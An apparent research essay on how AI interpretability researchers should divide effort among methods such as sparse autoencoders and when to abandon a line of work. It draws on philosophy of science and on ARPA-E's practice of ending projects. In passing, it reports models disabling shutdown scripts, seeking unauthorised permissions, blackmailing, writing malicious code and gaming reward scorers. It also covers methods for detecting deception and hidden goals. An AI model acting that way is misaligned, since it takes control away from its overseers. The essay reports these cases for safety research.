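A is twice as likely to succeed as B when the same number of people work on each, yet the group does best with three people on B. The tenth person on A adds less than 0.01 to A's chance of success, whereas the first person on B gives B a chance of 0.09.

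Bad news about B should reduce the number of people working on it. If B's ceiling falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the best division is nine people on A and one on B. If it falls below about 0.06, nobody should work on B.

Laudan distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it, so a researcher can work on a method she doesn't believe in, but Kitcher thinks this doesn't fully explain why she should. If she only wants to find the truth herself, she should pursue the more promising approach. Choosing the less promising one makes sense when she cares about what the whole community finds and knows that others are working on the more promising one.

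### Prizes, priority and lab directors

Few people choose a method for the good of their field, so Kitcher asks whether selfish researchers would divide themselves sensibly. He supposes that they all want a prize and everyone using a successful method has an equal chance of winning it. In the example, each successful method earns its own prize. When all ten people use A, each has a 5.8% chance of a prize, and the first to move to B would have a 9% chance. A second person would also gain by moving, but a third would not. The group ends up with eight people on A and two on B, and its chance of success is 0.63, almost the best possible.

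Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies this kind of reasoning to science's actual reward system, in which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and everyone else gets little. He argues that this rule allocates effort especially well when a second success would add little to the first. But it may not always produce the best division. In the example, if there is a single prize and each method is equally likely to be first when both succeed, only one person works on B.

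A second success may also be worth more in AI safety than in most of science. If two methods can each detect a deceptive model, a company can use one to check the other. Rewarding only the first success would then draw too few people to the second method.

The rewards in these models push people away from a crowded method. Fellowships and free tools may do the opposite by drawing newcomers to already popular methods. A fellow who chooses an unpopular method may have a better chance of an original discovery, but she has a harder time finding a mentor.

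Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. One researcher who switches to such a method can't make it succeed alone, so even selfish researchers may all stay with the popular one. His solution is the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. Training large dictionaries is this kind of work, so a lone researcher who wanted to continue working on SAEs would have depended on a large laboratory's releases.

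According to Kitcher, perseverance and personal investment might also help. Escalation of commitment, which makes researchers reluctant to abandon a method, may therefore be useful to the rest of the field. But this bias doesn't depend on how many others have stayed, so it could keep three people on B or all ten.

Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the defence of the priority rule assumes that published findings can be replicated. The rule discourages replication, since the person who repeats an experiment gets little credit. This is a serious problem for a weakened method, because the people who stay with it have a reason to announce new successes, but few others have a reason to check them.

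### Stubborn researchers and limited communication

In Kitcher's model, researchers all know how promising each method is, but real researchers have to find this out, and early results can mislead them. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) gives the example of stomach ulcers. In 1954 Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. His study was careful and convincing, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later revived it and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

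In Zollman's model, each researcher uses whichever of two methods she thinks is more likely to work. She tries it 1,000 times, then updates her estimates with her own results and those of the people she communicates with. A run of bad luck can drive everyone away from the better method. They then collect no new evidence about it, so they may never return to it.

The model represents stubbornness with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A researcher's estimate of a method's success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and after $s$ successes in $m$ trials it becomes

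$$\frac{\alpha+s}{\alpha+\beta+m}$$

Suppose two researchers both expect a new method to work 60% of the time and know the old one works 50% of the time. One starts with $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=2$, and the other with $\alpha=300$ and $\beta=200$. They then see the new method succeed in three of ten trials. The first researcher's estimate drops to 40%, so she goes back to the old method. The second researcher's estimate drops only to 59%, so she keeps testing the new one.

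In Zollman's simulations, groups chose the better method more often when each researcher saw results from only two neighbours than when everyone saw everything. Unlucky results then misled only a few researchers at a time, while others kept collecting evidence. Stubbornness could have the same effect, and very stubborn groups did best when they shared all their results. Groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree, even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concludes that disagreement helps only if it eventually ends.

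*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) extends such simulations to many more conditions. In the original model, the methods' success rates differed by a tenth of a percentage point. When the difference was one point and ten researchers made 1,000 trials each round, limited communication improved the chance of a correct answer by less than two points. At a difference of 2.5 points or more, it gave no benefit.

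Larger groups also gained little from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between methods, groups that shared everything chose correctly 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Groups in which each researcher had only two neighbours always chose correctly but took 1,977 rounds. Limited communication helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the methods were hard to tell apart.

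This is a stronger objection to limiting communication than to stubbornness. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that sharing less data would be an odd response to a shortage of good data. They would prefer that researchers keep testing both methods, whether from stubbornness or curiosity, or that a rule prevent anyone from rejecting a method until there is enough evidence. They also accept Zollman's more general claim that a field needs some temporary diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups solve problems, including people's inertia and their failure to pass on information accurately, seem different but all work by producing such diversity.

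Zollman (2025) now writes that broad questions about how social networks affect beliefs have no unequivocal answers until someone specifies the particulars. In SAE research, the usefulness of persistence depends on the task. Kantamneni and colleagues' study covered 113 datasets, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the field's loss of confidence in SAEs as classifiers. By contrast, few teams test SAEs on finding a model's hidden goal, and each test takes a lot of work. A stubborn minority is more useful there, because two or three unlucky results might otherwise put everyone off.

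Even then, new evidence about SAEs would not stop arriving as quickly as it does in Zollman's model, because critics can test the released dictionaries too.

### Is the turn away from SAEs an overcorrection?

agarriga calls the turn away from SAEs an overcorrection. He is answering people who tell him that SAEs don't work and imply that he should work on something else. He thinks SAEs already work fairly well. Many dictionary entries are hard to interpret, but a good portion aren't, and there is usually one that can predict a simple concept, such as whether a word starts with A.

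He also blames automatic scoring for Heap and colleagues' result on random networks, and expects the scoring to improve as language models learn to write more specific descriptions. He may be right, but better scoring could also make existing dictionaries look worse.

Concepts may be points lying between a few extreme examples, rather than directions. If so, he thinks dictionaries might start to work once researchers redesign them to match. He also suggests using reinforcement learning to choose which dictionary entries should be active, or continually adding new entries and discarding those that don't help.

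The division argument supports giving a few people time to try these ideas, preferably a different idea each. It doesn't show that there has been an overcorrection, because that depends on how many people still work on improving SAEs, and agarriga gives no estimate. Google DeepMind's decision to give SAE research lower priority doesn't settle this either, because one team may be right to leave even if the field still needs someone to continue the work.

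### A 2026 result from outside the dictionary

In July 2026, Anthropic reported a striking interpretability result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a small part of a model's activations that holds concepts the model can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information in the brain available for speech and deliberate thought. If the result depended on SAEs, it would be a good argument for having persisted with them.

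The researchers found these concepts with a method called the Jacobian lens. They make a mathematical estimate of how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the model's final layer, at the current token and every later one. They average this over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

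Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Multiplying them by $J_\ell$ translates them into the form they would take at the final layer, where the model's output weights turn them into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of various concepts into the part made up of a few lens directions and the rest. The first part contained only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

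The lens may also be useful for safety. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from biased scoring systems, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code.

Researchers calculate the Jacobian lens's directions from the model itself, one for each token in the vocabulary, without training an SAE or labelling examples. The method most closely resembles the logit lens, an older and simpler technique that applies the output weights directly to earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. Researchers who had kept working on lenses could fairly claim some vindication.

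Supporters of SAEs can also claim a little support from the new work, though it supports the idea behind SAEs more than the tool. The new work uses the superposition hypothesis to interpret its findings, and it describes activations as a sum of a few directions, usually no more than 25, from a long list. An SAE reconstructs activations in the same form, but its list is learned in training, while the list in the new work comes from the vocabulary.

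It gives another reason to distrust reconstruction error. The lens directions never capture more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so they would score very badly by the usual SAE measure. Yet the part they capture had by far the larger effect on what the model reported. agarriga treats the 80% that SAEs explain as a weakness, but for some purposes, which part a method captures may matter more than how much.

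The evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. The lens mostly finds concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is largely meaningless in about the first third of the layers. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, questioned the researchers while the report was still changing, and some of the later work answered their queries. Their criticism is useful, but an independent team would still need to test the lens. Neuronpedia now offers lens results for open models, which should make such a test easier.

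Anthropic still used SAEs in 2026. When it investigated why its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to gain permissions it hadn't been given, it found dictionary entries for security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing those entries made the model more aggressive, apparently because they helped it recognise what it shouldn't do. The experiment was informative, but it doesn't show that SAEs beat a strong baseline, because researchers could have thought of "security risk" beforehand and built a probe for it.

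The 2026 evidence supports continuing work on several interpretability methods, but it only modestly supports SAEs in particular. If everyone in the field had worked on SAEs in 2024, the lens might have taken longer to develop.

### Where the argument stops

The argument justifies keeping only a minority of researchers on a weakened method. In the example, the field does worse with seven people on B than with none, because too few are left on A. If Smith and colleagues were right that the field had over-invested in SAEs, the same argument implies that some SAE researchers should have left in 2024.

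An individual also can't use the argument without knowing what other people are doing. If all ten researchers tell themselves that the field needs a few holdouts, all ten will stay on B. A funder can better see how many people are working on each method, and can pay someone to take the risk of staying. Otherwise, that risk may fall on a student who needs a successful first paper.

The benefit also depends on the two methods failing for different reasons. Suppose the ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 are the chances that each method can work at all, and that $n$ people working on a workable method succeed with probability $1-0.7^n$. The results then depend on how the methods are related.

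| Relation between the methods | Ten on A | Seven on A, three on B |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can work | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| They are independent | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| B can work only if A can | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Kitcher's calculations assume that the two methods never both succeed, which makes dividing researchers between them look especially attractive. SAEs and linear probes probably tend to succeed or fail together, because both look for directions in a model's activations, as does the Jacobian lens. If a model represents an intention to deceive in some other form, all three could miss it. Someone who wants to protect the field against that possibility would do better to work on decomposing weights, or on tests of behaviour that don't look inside the model.

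Finally, the argument does not justify hiding bad results. Suppose that new evidence lowers B's ceiling to 0.05, but its supporters hide it and three people stay. The chance of success is then 0.57, slightly less than if everyone had moved to A. The models also give a practical reason for Lakatos's honesty rule. Stubborn researchers help in Zollman's simulations because they keep producing results that everyone else can use. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite a model in which some members simply try to win the community over to their view. Groups that shared more of their results coped best with such members.

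## Signals and rules for ending a line of research

Even if a field needs a few people to keep working on a weakened method, each team has to decide whether to be among them. One bad result is rarely enough to decide this, though several different signs of trouble might be. A team will find it easier to act on those signs if it has agreed beforehand what would make it stop.

### Signs that a method is failing

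A simple baseline's win is most informative when the method's supporters chose the task, because they can't easily say afterwards that the task was unsuitable. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on harmful requests, and a simple baseline did better. But a baseline may win because the test contains something that the real problem won't. In one audit, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. SAEs seemed to be the best tool for this, but Marks acknowledges that searching the training data by meaning also turned out to work well. He takes this as a sign that interpretability beats simple methods on fewer tasks than people had thought. Google DeepMind's team notes that the data those colleagues searched included some obviously suspicious documents, and doubts that such a search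 would work on a model with a real hidden goal.

If a method scores the same as a randomised control, such as a dictionary whose directions never moved from their random starting values, that is stronger evidence against the score than against the method. The team should set aside any successes that depended on that score and see what evidence is left.

Sometimes the original rationale fails and researchers carry on by trial and error, as some now do when they choose which layers of a model to edit. They can't predict whether the method will work on the next model. A failed rationale matters less for practical work than for research meant to explain something. For example, Anthropic's researchers only partly understood Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they steered it to stop it from recognising tests, but Google DeepMind's team still considers the project a success.

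When separate teams fail on different tasks, the method is the most obvious thing they have in common, but they may also share a tool. If three teams download the same dictionaries from one laboratory, a fault in the dictionaries' training could explain all three failures.

Supporters may also claim less after each failure. In the discussion with Marks, one researcher described SAEs as closer to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels, than to a way of discovering the directions a model really uses. Marks agreed, but he had always treated them that way, so he wasn't retreating. To use this sign fairly, an observer has to compare the same person's claims over time. A smaller claim can also be easier to test. Nanda's current view is that SAEs help with discovery but not with concepts researchers already know, and an experiment could refute either half.

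A final warning sign is that a method succeeds only in contrived settings, which was one of Nanda's complaints about SAEs in his exchange with Marks. Good methods often start this way too, because researchers begin with cases where they can check the answer. The sign is more worrying if the settings are no more realistic after two or three years.

### Adding up failures

Suppose a team starts out thinking that a method is as likely to be useful as not. It expects a useful method to fail half of its tests and a useless one to fail 90% of them. After one failure, the chance that the method is useful is

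$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.36$$

Each further independent failure multiplies the odds by 5/9, so after three the chance is about 15%.

| Evidence | Chance that the method is useful |
|---|---|
| No tests yet | 50% |
| One failure | 36% |
| Three independent failures | 15% |
| Three failures that share one flaw | 32% |
| Three independent failures and a convincing success | 46% |
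| Three independent failures and a contrived success | 18% |

The fourth row assumes that all three teams used the same faulty dictionaries. A useful method that failed the first test would then probably fail the other two as well. If the chance of each later failure is 90% for a useful method and 98% for a useless one, the second and third failures together lower the estimate by only four points.

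In this example, a convincing success counts for much more than a failure because a useful method succeeds half the time and a useless one only 10% of the time. One success can therefore raise the estimate from 15% back to 46%. But if the task is so contrived that a useless method would pass it 40% of the time, the estimate rises only to 18%.

The team has to count every test, including unpublished ones. Under these assumptions, three failures out of three tests are bad news, but three out of ten would be very good news. The team also has to guess how often a useful method fails, and supporters of the method will probably guess higher than critics. Both groups should write down their guesses before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to say that even a good method would have failed.

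A team can be right to continue even when success is unlikely. If a successful method would be worth 100 units and testing it would take work worth 5, a 15% chance of success justifies the test unless the team has a better use for its time.

### Google DeepMind's two-week rule

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team described how it now decides whether to continue a project. It starts with a goal that would help prepare for very capable AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and calls this a North Star. It then looks for a proxy task that would show progress towards that goal.

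The researchers try the simplest methods first, and advise others to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate. They did this when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems and knew it would be shut down before it could finish, but it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did, even when explicitly asked to let people shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied, so they stopped there without examining its activations.

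The explanation may not apply to every model. Google DeepMind's team reports that the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Still, the DeepMind team answered its question about Gemini without spending months on a more complicated method.

The team aims to drop a new direction if it shows no promising sign within about two weeks. Every few days, the researchers ask whether they have found anything interesting. When the time is up, they should ideally talk to someone outside the project. If they have been exploring without a proxy task and still can't find one, they may extend the time once, but the team advises against a second extension.

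The evidence also has to be relevant outside interpretability. A dictionary entry that seems to stand for "this is a test" is weak evidence by itself. Researchers have better evidence if steering the model with examples about testing changes how often it resorts to blackmail.

In its answers to objections, the team describes a gentler rule, under which researchers check in after two weeks and may continue if they still have ideas or see progress, provided they decide deliberately. This rule is easier to follow, but researchers can nearly always think of something else to try, so the stricter version, which allows only one extension, protects better against continuing for months by default.

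Under both versions, researchers can drop an approach and spend the next two weeks on another approach to the same problem. The team also accepts that some work, such as developing new model architectures, needs longer than two weeks.

### Good projects that a short limit would end

A short time limit will end some projects that would have succeeded. The table covers 100 hypothetical projects that each take 26 weeks to finish, and gives the total weeks of work per success. Under a two-week rule, only projects with a promising sign continue, and 10% of the bad projects show such a sign by luck.

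| Projects that would succeed | Good projects with a sign by week two | Weeks per success, no rule | Weeks per success, two-week rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 130 | 57 |
| 20% | 20% | 130 | 122 |
| 80% | 60% | 33 | 29 |

In the first row, the rule ends 8 of the 20 good projects but saves so much time that the team can try many more ideas. In the second row, good projects rarely show early signs, so the rule ends 16 of the 20 and saves little time per success. A team should therefore count how many of its past successes would have passed a two-week check.

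The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Google DeepMind's account, argues that nobody can predict what the most important breakthroughs will be useful for, and that Newton and Darwin would have struggled if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. This is a fair point about some kinds of science, but Newton also spent years on alchemy, so working without a deadline can prolong unproductive research too.

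Google DeepMind's team agrees that part of the field should explore freely, though its members disagree about how much. But it expects that too many researchers will choose exploratory work because they enjoy it, and it thinks researchers more often persist too long than give up too soon. The team doesn't count how many researchers explore freely and how many don't, and it admits it can't easily tell whether too many people are working on ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models.

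### When open exploration makes sense

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with fewer limits. For example, it spent a month or two trying to understand a chatbot's "Assistant" character. Its work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began with curiosity. According to Google DeepMind, the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that people were really using it. With this steering, the model blackmailed more often.

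A measurable target could have done harm here. If the researchers had searched for the change that produced the most blackmail, they might have created the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. They could safely aim to make the model stop noticing tests, but several ways of steering stopped it from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the researchers had to explore further to understand the difference.

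Google DeepMind makes an exception for Lindsey's team, citing the team's early access to new models and unusually good judgement. His researchers can also read private records of a model's training, so they are likely to find something interesting wherever they look.

The last row of the table shows why access matters. When 80% of projects would succeed, the two-week rule hardly reduces the work per success, and it ends 32 of the 80 good projects. Good judgement has a similar effect if it raises the share of a team's projects that succeed. But people are poor judges of their own research taste, and outsiders can verify early access more easily. A researcher who wants an exemption from the time limit could show that most of her earlier open-ended projects led to results that others could test.

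### How a US energy agency ends projects

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency, funds risky energy technology. Unlike staff at most public funders, ARPA-E's can shorten, extend or end a project after it has started. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's detailed internal records to study these decisions in *Know when to fold ’em*. They found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong.

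Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. This suggests staff were cutting weaker projects, but it doesn't prove they chose well, because a cut can itself disrupt a project and nobody knows what these projects would have produced later. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that a funder can take more risks at the start if it manages projects actively afterwards.

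*ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter from an outside assessment by the National Academies, describes these decisions in more detail, drawing on analysis by the same two researchers. Each quarter, the program director who oversees a group of projects rates each one green, yellow or red. Green means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed major milestones and may not recover.

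About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, but the agency ended far fewer early. The National Academies report that 25 of 440 completed projects, or about 6%, ended early. Elsewhere, the same chapter gives the total as only 234, which would make the share about 11%. All but three of the projects that ended early were red in their last quarter.

The agency has no fixed rule for ending projects, such as stopping any project rated red for two quarters in a row. The National Academies see an advantage in this, since a lead researcher's illness might explain both bad quarters. Of projects rated red in one quarter, 34% had a better rating in the next. If projects rated red for two quarters recover as often, about a third of those ended under such a rule would have improved by the following quarter.

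That figure probably makes the rule look worse than it would be. The agency had already ended some of the weakest red projects, so they could not appear in the next quarter's ratings. Staff also added or deleted milestones in at least 45% of projects and sometimes lowered targets that had proved too ambitious, so some of the recovered projects may have faced an easier test.

These data come from a funder that is willing to end projects, and not all funders are. An older US programme, the Advanced Technology Program (ATP), made 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004, and 77 of the projects ended early. According to ATP, only about 11 of those 77 (14%) ended for lack of technical progress. More than half ended because of business changes, such as a company's new strategy or new owner.

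None of this shows how much ending projects contributes to ARPA-E's success. Goldstein says in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* that recipients patented at twice the rate after their award, even after accounting for other known influences. But the agency also has an unusual way of choosing projects and works closely with researchers, and either could explain the increase.

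### Fixed rules and new decision-makers

Experiments can more easily separate the effects of different rules. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives to decide whether to continue with a failing new product. The executives were strongly biased towards continuing, so the researchers tested five ways to reduce the bias.

Boulding and colleagues found that better information didn't reduce the bias much, and neither did asking executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule they had written themselves. Committing them to a predetermined rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still, but nothing they tried removed the bias completely.

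Google DeepMind's stopping rule is partly set in advance, because the team as a whole aims for two weeks. But in exploratory projects, researchers may choose the proxy task after they know what they have found. This is a problem for researchers who plan to set their own stopping rules, because they would be setting the hardest part of the rule when they most want to pass it. An outsider who checks the project could help by asking what result would have counted as a failure.

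Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, also found that it helped to set a minimum target and change course if a project missed it. Making failure less threatening also worked well, as did judging people by how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. The last of these findings now looks doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues that followed the original procedure closely but did not find the effect. That study was about how people are held accountable, so it doesn't affect the finding about minimum targets.

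In the laboratory, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon found that a new decision-maker helped only under some conditions. The effect outside the laboratory is harder to judge. At ARPA-E, program directors usually serve three years, and 70% of projects changed director at least once. According to the National Academies, these projects were no more likely to end early than the others.

That gives little support to the hope that new directors will end failing projects, but the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect because so few projects ended early. Projects that ended early also had less time to get a new director, which would hide some of the effect. And changing the director left the same researchers in place, who had also been defending the project.

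### Passing the test without making progress

Once a rule can end a project, researchers have a reason to make sure their project passes. Even without being dishonest, they can choose a weak baseline, test on data that suits their method, or ask for an easier milestone. Changing an unrealistic milestone is often sensible, and ARPA-E's staff also raised milestones that were too easy. But if nobody records the old milestone and the reason for changing it, a later reader can't tell a project that sensibly corrected a milestone from a failed one that kept changing its milestones.

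A team could ask someone outside the project to choose the baseline and keep some test data hidden from the researchers. The researchers should be able to argue that a test is unfair, but only before they know the result. They should also keep the original target on record, so that if the project misses it, they can continue for a stated reason.

A time limit can also distort which projects people choose. If every project must show promise within two weeks, researchers will avoid those that need a month of data collection first. A team can check for this by comparing the projects it turned down with those it started. It can also schedule the first review for the earliest date when a good project would probably look different from a bad one, even if that takes three months.

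### Four ways to respond

A team that decides a method no longer deserves its main effort can still do several things with it.

| Response | When it makes sense | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Independent tests keep failing, and no use survives a strong baseline | Publish the failures and release the code |
| Shrink | The method has a small chance of a large benefit, and few others are working on it | Limit the number of people and give each a different idea |
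| Keep it as a tool | It does one job well enough, with little further work | Compare it regularly with other tools for that job |
| Hold | Nobody can test it fairly yet | Name the condition for returning, a review date and a person to check |

Google DeepMind's team combined two of these in 2025, when it did less research on SAEs but kept using them to explore models. This makes sense if Nanda is right about what SAEs do well, and it avoids an argument about whether they work in general. But researchers who keep a method as a tool may go on maintaining it after something simpler has replaced it.

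Putting research on hold suits problems that it is too early to study well. Google DeepMind's team thinks it will be extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, but finds the problem hard to study productively now because it doesn't know what such models will look like. A fairly clear condition for starting is that someone has built a capable model of this kind.

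The condition for resuming work is harder to write when a method has already failed. A team might say that it will return to SAEs if a new design beats a well-tuned linear probe on three tasks chosen by outsiders. The tasks would need to leave room for improvement, since no method could have beaten the probe by much in DeepMind's test on harmful requests. Without a date and a named person, a pause can also become a polite way to end the project without telling the students who still expect to return to it.

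### Who should decide

The researcher doing the work usually notices trouble first. She should be able to abandon an approach after two weeks and try another without a committee's permission. She is in a worse position to decide whether to end the whole project, because she may need a paper from it.

A team lead can move people to other work and has less to lose from one failure than the researchers doing the work, but she may have built her reputation on the method. Before she decides whether to end the work, she should ask someone with no stake in the result. If she goes against that advice, she should write down why.

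A funder sees more of the field but knows less about each experiment, and may mistake a temporary setback for failure. ARPA-E addresses this by dividing the task between its program directors and the agency's director. The program directors know the projects well, and the law requires them to recommend ending those that fail to meet expectations. The agency's director makes the decision, according to the National Academies.

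An AI safety funder could use a similar division for large grants, with a technical adviser who follows the work and someone else who decides whether to continue it. This would be too elaborate for a fellow with a twelve-week project. She needs to know that stopping in week four won't leave her without a stipend or a reference. A funder could promise to pay her for the remaining eight weeks if someone outside the project reviews her evidence and agrees that she should work on something else.
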